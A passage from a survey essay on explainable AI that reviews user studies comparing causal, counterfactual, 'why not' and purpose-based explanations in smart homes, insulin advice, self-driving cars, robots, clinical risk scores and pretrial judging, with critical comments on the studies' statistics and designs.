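| What if everyone had gone out? | It would still have stayed in its dock. | Prediction about a case the user chose |
| How can I get it to start? | Charge it above 50% and leave the house. | Instruction |

A "why not" answer can be causal or counterfactual, and in working systems it often only reports an unmet condition. ExplainTAP, a smart-home tool by Gallo, Maenza and colleagues, records which conditions the current situation does and doesn't meet, then writes its "why" and "why not" explanations from that record. Rewording such a report as a counterfactual can make it false. For example, if a device didn't start because someone was at home and its battery was too low, it is false to say "It would have started if nobody had been at home."

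Someone who asks "what if" wants to know the outcome of a particular change, while someone who asks "how to" wants to find a change that would produce a particular outcome. An applicant at Beckers's imaginary bank has a salary of $75,000 and needs 225,000 points to get a loan. Each dollar of salary counts once, and each dollar in her balance counts five times. If she asks what would happen with a balance of $28,000, the bank can apply its rule (75,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 215,000) and tell her that it would still refuse her. If she asks how to get the loan, the bank has to search for a change that works, such as a balance of $30,000. The search that Wachter and colleagues describe answers this "how to" question.

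Trapp and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations directly answer both "how to" and "what if" questions. Counterfactuals do answer "how to" questions, at least when the user can make the change. But each counterfactual answers only one "what if" question, and the system rather than the user chooses which one.

Designers now often use a longer list, Liao and colleagues' XAI Question Bank. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes it as containing more than 50 questions in nine categories. Besides "why", "why not" and "what if", the categories include "how to be that" (what would produce another outcome), "how to still be this" (what could change without affecting the outcome), and questions about the system's data and performance. Liao and colleagues later matched the categories to techniques for generating explanations, so that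 designers can choose a technique that suits a user's question.

Users' questions don't always fit the question bank's categories. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a project on predicting adverse events in which users asked about their own workflow, in more specific terms than the bank uses, and sometimes only hinted at what they wanted to know, so the designers had to translate their questions into the bank's terms. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reports that people using an AI system repeatedly had needs that the bank didn't cover at all. Counts of how many users want "why" or "how to" explanations therefore depend partly on who sorted the questions.

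### "Why" answers against "why not" answers

The best-known early comparison is *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009). Context-aware systems act on sensor data instead of commands, so users often can't tell what triggered an action. The system in this study used body temperature, heart rate and pace to detect whether someone was exercising.

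More than 200 people saw examples of the system's decisions. Different groups also received automatically generated answers to different questions, while a control group received none. Everyone then took a test of how well they understood the system.

People who read "why" answers understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who read "why not" answers understood it less well than the "why" group but still performed adequately on the tasks. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) also conclude from the study that rules help people understand a system, especially when they give the reason for what it did.

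A "why not" answer that reports an unmet condition is itself causal, so the study may have compared two kinds of causal explanation, and its result is not good evidence for causal explanations over counterfactual ones. The result also fits slightly poorly with the contrastive theory of explanation. If a system has only two outputs, "why exercising?" and "why not resting?" have the same fact and the same foil, so good answers to them should be about equally informative. The difference may arise because "why not" answers tend to contain more negatives, which readers may find harder to understand. Some of the counterfactuals in Trapp's study also had this problem.

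Later experiments have not clearly repeated the advantage of "why" answers. The closest are the SafeLimit and ChemSafe experiments, which found no significant difference in prediction between causal and counterfactual explanations. Neither included a plain "why not" answer, so they don't contradict the 2009 result either. For trust, the SafeLimit study by Warren and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the causal group trusting the app least, but its causal sentences conveyed much less than a rule does.

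### Which questions people want answered

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey used scenarios about four real-world applications to study what people want to know. In the first experiment, participants said what information they would want in each situation. In the second, they chose among types of information, and Lim and Dey checked whether receiving the chosen type satisfied them.

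People wanted to know much more than why an application had acted as it did, including what it had sensed and how certain it was. Their demand for information varied with the application and the circumstances, and it rose when more was at stake. Lim and Dey went on to build software that answers eight types of question, whereas most earlier systems answered little beyond "why" and "why not".

The most secure finding from this period is probably that people ask many kinds of questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) found this again with household robots in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* They showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing chores such as folding clothes or clearing up a spill, and asked what questions the robot should be able to answer. They sorted the participants' 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. The largest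 category, with 21.4% of the questions, was about details of how the robot had carried out the task. Questions about the robot's capabilities came next, with 12.6%.

Participants also rated how important each of their questions was. They gave the highest average ratings to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct. Why-questions had the second-lowest average. These ratings fit the earlier finding about stakes, because the highly rated questions were mostly about safety and things going wrong.

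The low rating for "why" is striking because the field has concentrated on why-questions, but the set-up may partly explain it. The videos came from public demonstrations in which the robots mostly did what they were supposed to do, and only a few of the written reports described failures, such as a broken plate. Participants therefore saw little that would surprise them into asking why. Users might rate the question differently just after their own robot had made a mistake, such as throwing away their post.

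The ratings also do not show that people would like counterfactual explanations. A user who asks a robot "What would you do if a child ran into the kitchen?" is asking about the future and chooses the condition. A counterfactual explanation such as "I would have stopped if a child had run in" is about a past decision. Users can ask the question to check whether a robot is safe to have around, but they cannot check this from an explanation of a single past decision.

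People new to robotics asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or what state the room was in, while those with more experience asked more about how it makes decisions and how it would cope with difficulties. A smart home or robot that gives everyone the same kind of explanation may therefore suit experienced users better than new ones, or the reverse.

### Advice about insulin

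Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether an explanation designed to answer the contrastive question helps the people who receive it. Their participants were healthy volunteers who imagined having type 1 diabetes and using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The advice was fictitious and followed fixed rules. Six factors affected it, including planned exercise, alcohol and hours of sleep, while three others, such as mood, did not.

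The study compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation:

- Rule-based: the temperature is below 10 degrees, so the system advises a lower dose; above 30 degrees, it would have advised a normal dose.
- Example-based: yesterday was similar, and the same advice proved correct; two months ago it was much hotter, and a normal dose proved correct.

The rule-based explanation is a causal statement followed by a counterfactual, much like Wachter and colleagues' loan example. The example-based explanation gives two real cases and leaves the reader to work out where the boundary lies. Because the rule-based group got both a causal statement and a counterfactual, the experiment shows what people gain from having the two together, but not which of them works better.

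The first experiment tested understanding in 45 people, split into three equal groups. All participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice, and two of the groups also saw explanations. They then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and picked which of the three factors on screen had decided it. Finally, they rated their own understanding.

| Measure | Rule-based compared with no explanation | Example-based compared with no explanation |
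| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the decisive factor | Better (p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .796) |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Rating of own understanding | Higher (p = .001) | No significant difference (p = .283) |

People who had read the rules were better at identifying which factor the system was using, and they felt they understood the system better. They were not significantly better at predicting its advice (p = .264 across the three groups). The article prints the same F statistic, 14.816, for predicting the advice as for identifying the factor, which must be a mistake, because in a design like this a p value of .264 corresponds to an F of about 1.4.

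The article's discussion also slightly overstates its results by reporting that rules made people feel they understood more than examples did, a difference that was not significant (p = .072).

How well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted it (r = −.007, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.3 to .3, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Later work supports this older finding. In the first SafeLimit and ChemSafe experiment, people also rated one kind of explanation as more helpful without predicting any better after reading it.

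The experiment may have missed a benefit of rules for prediction. The task may have been too easy to leave room for improvement, since people with no explanation already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Also, with 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation.

Van der Waa and colleagues attribute the result to missing causal information. Several participants found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held, for instance why hot weather should affect the dose. That question is about the reasoning behind the rule rather than the single decision, and neither a one-sentence causal explanation nor a counterfactual answers it.

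### Following wrong advice

The second experiment, with 45 new participants, used a system that was right only two-thirds of the time because its thresholds were slightly off. For example, the correct rule called for a lower dose if someone planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the system used 20 minutes. During the 18 practice cases, participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct. In the 30 test cases, they saw the advice and any explanation, then chose a dose themselves.

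Neither rule-based nor example-based explanations led to significantly more correct decisions (p = .192), but people followed the system's advice more often with example-based explanations (p < .001) or rule-based ones (p = .049) than with none. A rule that states its threshold should have helped people decide correctly, because once feedback showed that 18 minutes of exercise was enough to need a lower dose, they could infer that the system's limit of 20 was wrong.

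The result for rules is much less certain than the result for examples. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person from the rule-based group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and they note that this affected the outcome. The exclusion raised the group's average, and the p value was only just below .05.

The article concludes that explanations made people follow advice more often "even when incorrect", but the test it reports combines correct and incorrect advice. The accuracy results still support the conclusion. Each extra time a person follows correct advice, she gains a correct decision, and each extra time she follows wrong advice, she loses one. If an explanation makes her follow the advice six more times in 30 cases without changing her number of correct decisions, three of those six pieces of advice must have been wrong. In the experiment, accuracy rose slightly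 with explanations, though not significantly, so probably somewhat less than half of the extra advice people followed was wrong.

Participants seem to have had only a rough idea of how reliable the system was. In this experiment they estimated its accuracy at 75% on average, but it was actually 67%. In the first experiment, where the system was always right but nobody received feedback, the estimate was also 75%. An explanation that makes advice more convincing is risky for people who can't tell how often the advice is wrong.

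### Lights, rules and the feeling of control at home

At home the stakes are usually lower, and people may not want an explanation. *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012) reported interviews with 21 people, who often understood everyday intelligent systems without explanations and tended to expect that looking at one would not be worth the effort. Those systems were cheap and already in wide use, so mistakes had minor consequences.

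In *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception of Smart Home Lighting*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied Philips Hue lights through ten interviews and an online experiment in which 452 people considered three everyday scenarios. Participants had a positive attitude towards explanations and preferred "system-based" explanations to "user-based" ones, but receiving an explanation could make them feel less in control of the lights.

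That preference is between two types of explanation that, as their names suggest, differ in whether they centre on the system or on the user. Either type could be causal or counterfactual, so the preference doesn't show which of those forms people prefer. The loss of control is more relevant. Dai and colleagues found it among people who said they liked explanations, so satisfaction questionnaires can miss it. An explanation may remind people that the lights act on their own. A counterfactual that names something the user can change might restore some of the feeling of control, or it might sound like an instruction. Researchers would have to measure perceived control for both causal and counterfactual explanations.

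In *Context-dependent Explainable Daily Automations* (2025), Gallo, Maenza and colleagues had people change the rules of a smart home. The tool ExplainTAP looks for automations that interfere with each other or with a goal such as saving energy. For instance, one rule might open the windows when the air quality is poor, which cools the room and causes a second rule to turn on the heating. The tool explains the problem and suggests repairs, such as opening the windows only if the heating is off.

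Such a repair is also an answer to "how to", but it changes the rules, whereas the counterfactuals in Trapp's system change only the situation. The refused bank customer can change only her situation because she has no say in how the bank decides, while the owner of a smart home can change both. If the same problem comes back every evening, a better rule will help the owner more than learning what would have prevented it once.

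Gallo and colleagues tested ExplainTAP with 25 students, who each tried to find and solve three problems with a visual dashboard and three with a chatbot. The chatbot scored 78.3 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and the dashboard 47.7, a large and statistically significant difference. Students also found problems easier to detect and resolve with the chatbot. Both versions explained the problem and suggested solutions, so the scores reflect the interface and don't measure which part of the content people valued.

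In written comments on the dashboard, eight students praised the suggested solutions and five praised the explanations of what had gone wrong. Nine mentioned the chatbot's step-by-step guidance. These numbers are small and reflect only what students happened to write down, but they are consistent with the preference for a solution in Trapp's projector scene.

The most common complaint about the dashboard, made by 16 of the 25 participants, was that it did not make clear whether a change had solved the problem. A student could read the explanation, pick a repair, click "Resolve" and still not know whether the heating would come on again. Gallo and colleagues plan a further study of how well the tools help people find and fix faulty rules, which the usability scores and ratings of ease could not measure.

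## Explanations of self-driving cars and robots

Most of the systems in the studies so far apply rules to a few facts. A self-driving car also has a destination, so a passenger who asks why it changed lane may want a purpose-based (teleological) explanation, such as "to reach the exit". People mention a car's goals even when researchers ask only for a description, and they tend to rate explanations higher when the explanations seem to be about goals. In the main study of this kind, counterfactual explanations did slightly worse than causal or purpose-based ones, but the counterfactual explanations also differed from the others in much more than wording.

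### One stop at a crossing

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, distinguish purpose-based explanations from counterfactual and "mechanistic" ones. Mechanistic explanations cite something that came before the outcome and led to it, so they are causal explanations of the usual kind. Suppose a self-driving car turns a corner and stops at a crossing:

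- Causal: The car stopped because pedestrians were crossing.
- Counterfactual: If no pedestrians had been crossing, the car would not have stopped.
- Purpose-based: The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross.

Knowing a system's goal helps people predict what it will do when circumstances change. A passenger who knows that the car is heading for a certain exit can expect it to find another route if the road is closed. In Woodward's terms, knowing the goal lets people answer many what-if questions. But the goal doesn't specify what triggers an action, such as how close pedestrians have to be before the car stops.

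An "if" sentence can also convey a purpose, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians." This sentence changes the car's action and gives the consequence, whereas the counterfactual in the list changes the cause and gives a different action. The purpose sentence isn't a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense, because it doesn't identify what would have made the car drive on.

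Gyevnar and colleagues expected people to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a car, predicting its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. People who do this might find the usual counterfactual explanation unsatisfying. Purposes may matter for simpler systems too. For instance, someone refused a loan might reasonably expect the explanation to mention the bank's financial goals.

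### Explaining the blue car in one's own words

In the first part of the study, 54 people in the United States watched short animations of traffic from above, in which one car was blue. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenes. In one scene, the blue car braked sharply when a ball rolled onto the road from behind a truck. Participants knew the blue car's destination, and half of them read that the car was self-driving.

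For each scene, participants responded in their own words to four requests: describe what the car did, explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, explain how the scene influenced it, and describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently. The researchers kept 1,347 usable answers, 986 of them to the last three requests.

According to the ratings in the second part of the study, 73% of the 986 answers contained at least two kinds of explanation. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases that the researchers took as signs of purpose, such as "in order to" and "to let". They also counted "have to" and "need to", which can express a constraint instead of a goal, so the share that expressed a purpose may be lower.

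Counterfactuals seem to have been the hardest to write. They were the longest answers, averaging about 25 words, and the researchers had fewer usable ones. In some scenes, such as one where the car slowed for a sharp bend, participants struggled to think of a change that would have made it behave differently.

### How other people rated the explanations

In the second part, 382 new participants each watched one scene and rated 13 of the explanations that others had written for it. They rated how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the last three ratings into a quality score.

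The table compares answers to the causal and purpose-based requests with answers to the counterfactual request. The figures are regression coefficients with 95% confidence intervals.

| Request | Quality | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | +.10 (.05 to .14) | +.04 (.01 to .08) |
| Purpose-based | +.09 (.05 to .13) | +.04 (−.01 to .09) |

The differences in quality are statistically clear but small, probably no more than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Causal and purpose-based answers did about equally well.

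The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions. The statistical model fit worse without this factor than without either the factor for other road users or the one for road layout and traffic laws. Answers to the counterfactual request that mentioned a goal also tended to get better ratings than those that didn't.

This doesn't prove that mentioning a goal improves an explanation, because the same person rated both its quality and its concern with goals, and someone who liked it may have given it high marks for both. The requests provide a better test because the researchers controlled them. Answers to the purpose-based request seemed more concerned with goals than the other answers, but they were rated no higher in quality than the causal answers. Perhaps any benefit from mentioning goals was offset because these answers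 mentioned other road users less often, and raters valued that information too.

Raters also had a particular reason to value explanations that mentioned the car's goal. Unlike the writers, they did not know where it was going, so these explanations gave them new information.

Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people attribute goals to self-driving cars as readily as to human drivers. Explanations seemed to focus equally on goals, and got similar quality ratings, whether or not their writers thought the car drove itself. This is good evidence about how people write explanations but weaker evidence about how they respond to them, because the rating questions described the car as self-driving to all participants. The researchers also warn that, after an accident, a sentence such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could draw attention away from the designers' responsibility.

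### Free text and matched sentences

These results seem to conflict with the SafeLimit experiments, where people often rated counterfactual explanations above causal ones that cited the same feature. But for the counterfactuals in the driving study, writers were asked to change the scene rather than to write an explanation, and were told that the car's new actions did not have to be good ones. Raters then judged the answers as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did.

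One answer about the crossing, "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking," gives no cause for the stop and was rated 2.13 out of 5 for quality. Another writer said that without pedestrians the car could have sped up immediately instead of stopping. That answer scored 4.33, not far below the best causal (4.78) and purpose-based (4.8) answers that the researchers print for the same scene.

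Those writing the explanations also had to choose a foil, the alternative outcome to compare with what the car did. SafeLimit has only two possible outcomes, but a car that stops could have slowed down, swerved or driven on. A rater who wondered why the car took the corner so slowly would learn little from a counterfactual about the car driving through the crossing.

Most answers mixed several kinds of explanation, so the ratings show how readers judge answers written when a certain kind was requested, not pure examples of that kind. This probably makes the kinds look more alike than they are, while the unusual request for counterfactuals may make them look worse. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that separating the kinds would make the explanations less like those people really give. That is a fair defence for a study of what people value in everyday explanations, but it doesn't help a designer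 choose between a causal and a counterfactual explanation of the same situation.

Both sets of results could therefore be right. People may prefer a counterfactual when two sentences contain nearly the same information, but still prefer a fuller account of the car's reasons when one is available. Researchers could test this by showing people the same driving scenes with matched causal, counterfactual and purpose-based sentences, like the three about the crossing.

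### Goals people already know

Explaining a robot's action by its goal is much less useful to someone who set that goal. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people at universities to rate, from 1 to 5, the usefulness of six explanations for each of a kitchen robot's surprising actions. In the paper's opening example, the user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, but it goes there without picking them up.

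| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| The action only | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal only | 1.59 |
| The key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |

The user in the example already knows that the robot is supposed to load the dishwasher. She needs to know that the door is closed and the robot has to open it first. The low rating for goals is therefore compatible with the driving study, in which raters did not know the destination. Both results fit Hilton's view that a good explanation supplies what the listener lacks. Each extra point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3.

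When people don't know a system's goal, they may infer the wrong one from other information. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a test in which people used explanations of a program's decisions to identify its goal, such as eating dots or surviving. With one explanation method, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

### Which facts to put after "because"

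Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, also report strong preferences for "causal" explanations of driving. They tested whether people prefer causes that a program finds by causal reasoning to causes it finds by simpler rules of thumb (heuristics). They did not compare causal explanations with counterfactual ones.

Their simulated car chooses actions using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available, the probability of each result and the reward for reaching it. To find a cause, the program changes part of this model and checks whether the car would have acted differently. It reasons counterfactually, but the passenger reads a "because" sentence. One of the algorithms scores each possible cause:

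ρ = σ / (t · (1 + β))

Here β is the number of other facts the program has to change before this one makes a difference, and t is the number of ways it tries of changing them. For each way that doesn't change the action by itself, the program calculates what share of this fact's possible values would then change the action, and σ is the sum of these shares.

In an invented example, the right lane can be empty, busy or blocked, and the car moved into it because it was empty. If the car would have stayed where it was had the lane been busy or blocked, then σ = 2/3, t = 1 and β = 0, so the score is 0.67. A fact that mattered only after one other change would have β = 1, which halves its score.

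In the user study, 189 people from the United States and Canada watched three clips of simulated highway driving and ranked seven explanations for each action. Four came from the causal method and three from older heuristic methods, and all used the same "because" template. In one example, the heuristic explanation for moving right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the estimated time to a collision in that lane was 2 seconds and that the right lane was empty.

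People preferred the causal method whenever both methods used the same type of information. But a heuristic explanation that cited facts about the scene ranked above causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. Rewards come closest to a purpose because they define the car's goal, though a phrase about a reward may not sound like a purpose. The longer example suggests that people may have valued completeness as well as better reasoning.

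### "Why not" answers from cars and robots

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, compared four types of explanation in an experiment with 101 people in the UK. Each group saw the same pictures of traffic scenes, with captions supposedly written by a self-driving car, and then took a 30-question quiz.

The "why" and "why not" captions were both causal. "Why" captions explained what the car did, and "why not" captions explained what it couldn't do, for instance that it couldn't continue because another vehicle had pulled out unexpectedly. "What if" captions described what would follow if the car took a certain action, not what would have made it act differently. "What" captions were meant to give no reasons, but one example in the thesis, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", explains the stop by its purpose.

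Omeiza, Webb and colleagues report in *Towards Accountability* that the type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions, and that contrastive explanations can improve accountability. In the quiz, accountability meant identifying who had broken a traffic rule. The template for "why not" captions required an emphatic statement of the rule in collisions and near misses. That statement may have helped people answer those questions more than the contrast did.

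Omeiza also had 20 people rate the correctness of automatically generated explanations for real driving videos. For stops, an average of 14 of the 20 rated the causal explanation fully correct, and 13 rated the counterfactual one fully correct. This compares the two forms directly, but only on accuracy, not on which one people prefer.

Winikoff (2026) tested contrastive explanations that are not counterfactual in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. His example is a robot that uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that it wants kitchen coffee and that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer has only two parts, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own. The program keeps only the parts that distinguish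 the fact from the foil, much as Lipton recommends.

The experiment used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and the analysis included 104 people. When people compared the two answers side by side, they preferred the contrastive answer in two scenes and the full answer in two others, with no significant preference in the other two. In one scene where people preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer was based on the assumption that they wondered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Choosing the wrong foil seems to have made the explanation worse, as Lipton's account would predict.

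Earlier in the survey, each participant had received full answers, contrastive answers or none. Those given contrastive answers trusted both systems more than those given full answers, but neither group's trust differed significantly from that of those given none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust.

### A cause followed by a counterfactual

A robot can give both a causal and a counterfactual explanation. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that answers "why A and not B?" with a reason and a matching counterfactual. In the paper's example, a robot running a memory exercise ends it after a wrong answer. When a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence, the robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at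 0.7 or below. The counterfactual adds a threshold, as in the loan example from Wachter and colleagues.

An experiment with a simpler system suggests that adding a counterfactual may have a cost. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, put a robot in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to start conversations with passers-by. The 92 participants were people who came up to it and took a short test on its tablet. They received one of three messages about what the robot had just done:

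- Description: It tried to get Person A to talk to it.
- Cause: It did so because Person A was looking at it.
- Cause and counterfactual: It did so because Person A was looking at it, and otherwise it would have tried Person B.

Participants then predicted what the robot would do in a similar scene with an extra person. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. The average scores were .06 with the description, .23 with the cause and .03 with both the cause and the counterfactual. The researchers report that the cause significantly improved predictions and that adding the counterfactual removed the benefit.

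The published averages don't support such a firm conclusion. The average scores of the two groups that received a cause differ by .20, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about .9. With 31 people in each group, this gives a test statistic of about 0.9, but significance requires about 2. The reported result corresponds to about 2.6, so either the averages or the test contains an error, or the analysis included an adjustment the article doesn't describe.

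If the effect is real, the extra sentence may have given passers-by too much to take in. Love and colleagues also suggest it may have misled them about the robot's intentions. Someone who reads that the robot would have approached Person C if C had been more engaged might think it really wanted to talk to C and settled for A. The researchers kept the test short and did not ask people which message they liked, so the experiment can't show whether people would still have preferred the longer one.

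## How preference differs between patients, doctors, judges and applicants

Most participants in the studies so far were onlookers, who judged decisions about strangers or imagined themselves in a scenario. In real life, people who encounter an automated decision are usually either affected by it or responsible for the final decision. Loan applicants and patients are in the first group, while judges and doctors, who receive the system's output as advice, are in the second. A counterfactual explanation can give an applicant something to try, but a judge can't change a defendant's record, so she can learn from it only how the system works. The few studies of these groups suggest that people who decide get less from counterfactuals than people who are affected, but almost none compared the two groups directly.

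### Patients and physicians

A recent study used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with patient proxies, people who stand in for patients. According to a news report on Bioengineer.org, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations of an AI diagnosis, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

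This result most naturally means that patients liked counterfactuals more than physicians did. Patients may still have liked causal explanations as much as counterfactuals, or more, so the result doesn't show that hospitals should give them counterfactuals instead.

Roese's account would explain the difference by what each group can do. A patient who learns that a lower blood sugar level would have led to another diagnosis can start to plan, while the physician is still trying to establish what is wrong. On Hilton's account, the counterfactual would tell a physician less that is new, because she can often work out for herself which test result would have changed the diagnosis. Byrne's theory suggests the opposite, because physicians should find it easier than lay people to imagine a patient with different results. In the ChemSafe experiments, though, familiarity with the subject made no such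 difference.

Physicians and patients differ in both position and knowledge, so comparing them can't separate Roese's explanation from Hilton's. Researchers could separate the two by asking physicians to imagine being the patient in half of the scenarios. If position matters, physicians should be more satisfied with counterfactuals in that half, even though their medical knowledge is the same in both.

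Study participants who stand in for patients also aren't ill themselves. A real patient who reads "if you had stopped smoking, the result would have been different" may feel blamed, but someone playing a patient for half an hour probably wouldn't.

### Nurses and physicians with a risk score

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) studied only people who have to act on the system's output. They recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems and showed them warnings from a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers had trained the model on 284,302 hospital admissions. The study used five synthetic patients, all of whom the model rated as high-risk.

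Each warning came with three explanations, which programs had generated from the model:

- Attribution: a score for each measurement, showing how much it raised the predicted risk.
- Counterfactual: a set of changed measurements that would have taken the patient below the high-risk threshold.
- Rule-based: a list of conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20, that together were enough to keep the patient above the threshold whatever else changed.

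The attribution and the rule are both causal explanations, since they cite actual features of the patient. The attribution also weights each feature and contains an implicit contrast, because it measures each feature against a baseline, here the median of 100 patients from the training data.

Beckers's imaginary bank shows how this works when a model adds up points. The model adds the applicant's salary of $75,000 to five times her balance of $25,000. If a typical customer has a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $30,000, the applicant's salary lowers her score by 15,000 points compared with that customer's, and her balance lowers it by 5 × 5,000 = 25,000. She learns that her balance hurt her more than her salary, but not that another $5,000 in the bank would be enough for approval, which a counterfactual would show.

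For each patient, the clinicians first ranked the five measurements they considered most important as signs of danger. They then saw the three explanations in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated statements about the explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Average after each explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
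| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The attribution explanations did significantly better than the other two in every row, though by only about a fifth of a point on the three ratings. The counterfactuals did about as well as the rules. So the clinicians preferred attributions, which are one kind of causal explanation, but did not favour causal explanations in general over counterfactual ones.

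Each participant rated each explanation type five times during the cases and once more at the end of the survey. In the final ratings, the types no longer differed significantly in their effect on trust or understanding. This is probably because there were fewer ratings, since attributions' estimated lead over counterfactuals on trust was larger at the end (0.24 points, p = .059) than during the cases (0.17 points, p = .007).

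The content of the explanations favoured attributions too. Brown and colleagues included in each attribution the five measurements with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it mentioned every measurement the other two did. Attributions covered 5.6 measurements on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other two types. The ranking task also favoured attributions, because an attribution is already close to a ranked list of important measurements.

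Doctors also have little use for this kind of counterfactual as advice. In one example, the patient would have dropped below the threshold with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. The model links supplementary oxygen to risk because patients who get a lot of it tend to be very ill, just as a safety deposit box is a sign of wealth at Beckers's bank. But giving the patient less oxygen could harm them within minutes, whereas an applicant who follows bad advice may waste a year saving.

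The physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them than before, while the nurses' opinion didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do. The analysis compared the two professions' overall ratings, but not which types of explanation each preferred.

Thirty of the 39 participants preferred a short attribution, with only the top few measurements, to a complete one. According to the article, clinicians "generally prefer" to see several types of explanation together, but only 18 of the 39 did.

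Fifteen of those 18 wanted attributions in the combination, 15 wanted counterfactuals and 13 wanted rules, while seven wanted all three. These figures imply that 12 wanted both an attribution and a counterfactual. Clinicians who rated counterfactuals lower may still have found them a useful addition, just as Wachter and colleagues follow a "because" sentence with an "if" sentence.

Counterfactuals seem to do better for images. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people that compared computer-generated counterfactual images with two kinds of saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the result. The counterfactuals scored higher on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. Saliency maps don't show what about those parts mattered, whereas a counterfactual image shows how the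 picture would have to look for a different result. The experiment is better evidence about images than about doctors, but it is a reason not to conclude from the risk-score study that attributions always do better in medicine.

### Judges and changes that never happened

American judges often have to decide quickly whether to release a defendant before trial. Some courts give them the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that uses the defendant's age, any other charge pending at the time of the offence and seven facts about past encounters with the law. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. A local table then converts these results into a recommendation, from simple release to detention or close monitoring, which the judge is free to ignore.

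In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues added counterfactual explanations to these recommendations and asked eight sitting judges to think aloud as they used them. The judges came from two states, had served for an average of 16.4 years and already worked with the assessment. The cases were invented but modelled on real ones from Iowa.

The researchers labelled the possible recommendations A to F, from least to most restrictive. A judge first read about the defendant, saw the recommendation and made a decision. She then saw two boxes of counterfactuals. One listed each single change to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation less restrictive, and the other listed those that would have made it more restrictive. With only nine facts to vary, the researchers could check all the possibilities instead of searching for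 the nearest one. Finally, she said whether she wanted to change her decision.

A judge could use such a list to check how fragile a recommendation is. If one extra missed court date would move a defendant from B to E, the recommendation perhaps deserves less trust. A judge who thinks one of the facts shouldn't count could also use the list to see what the system would recommend without that fact.

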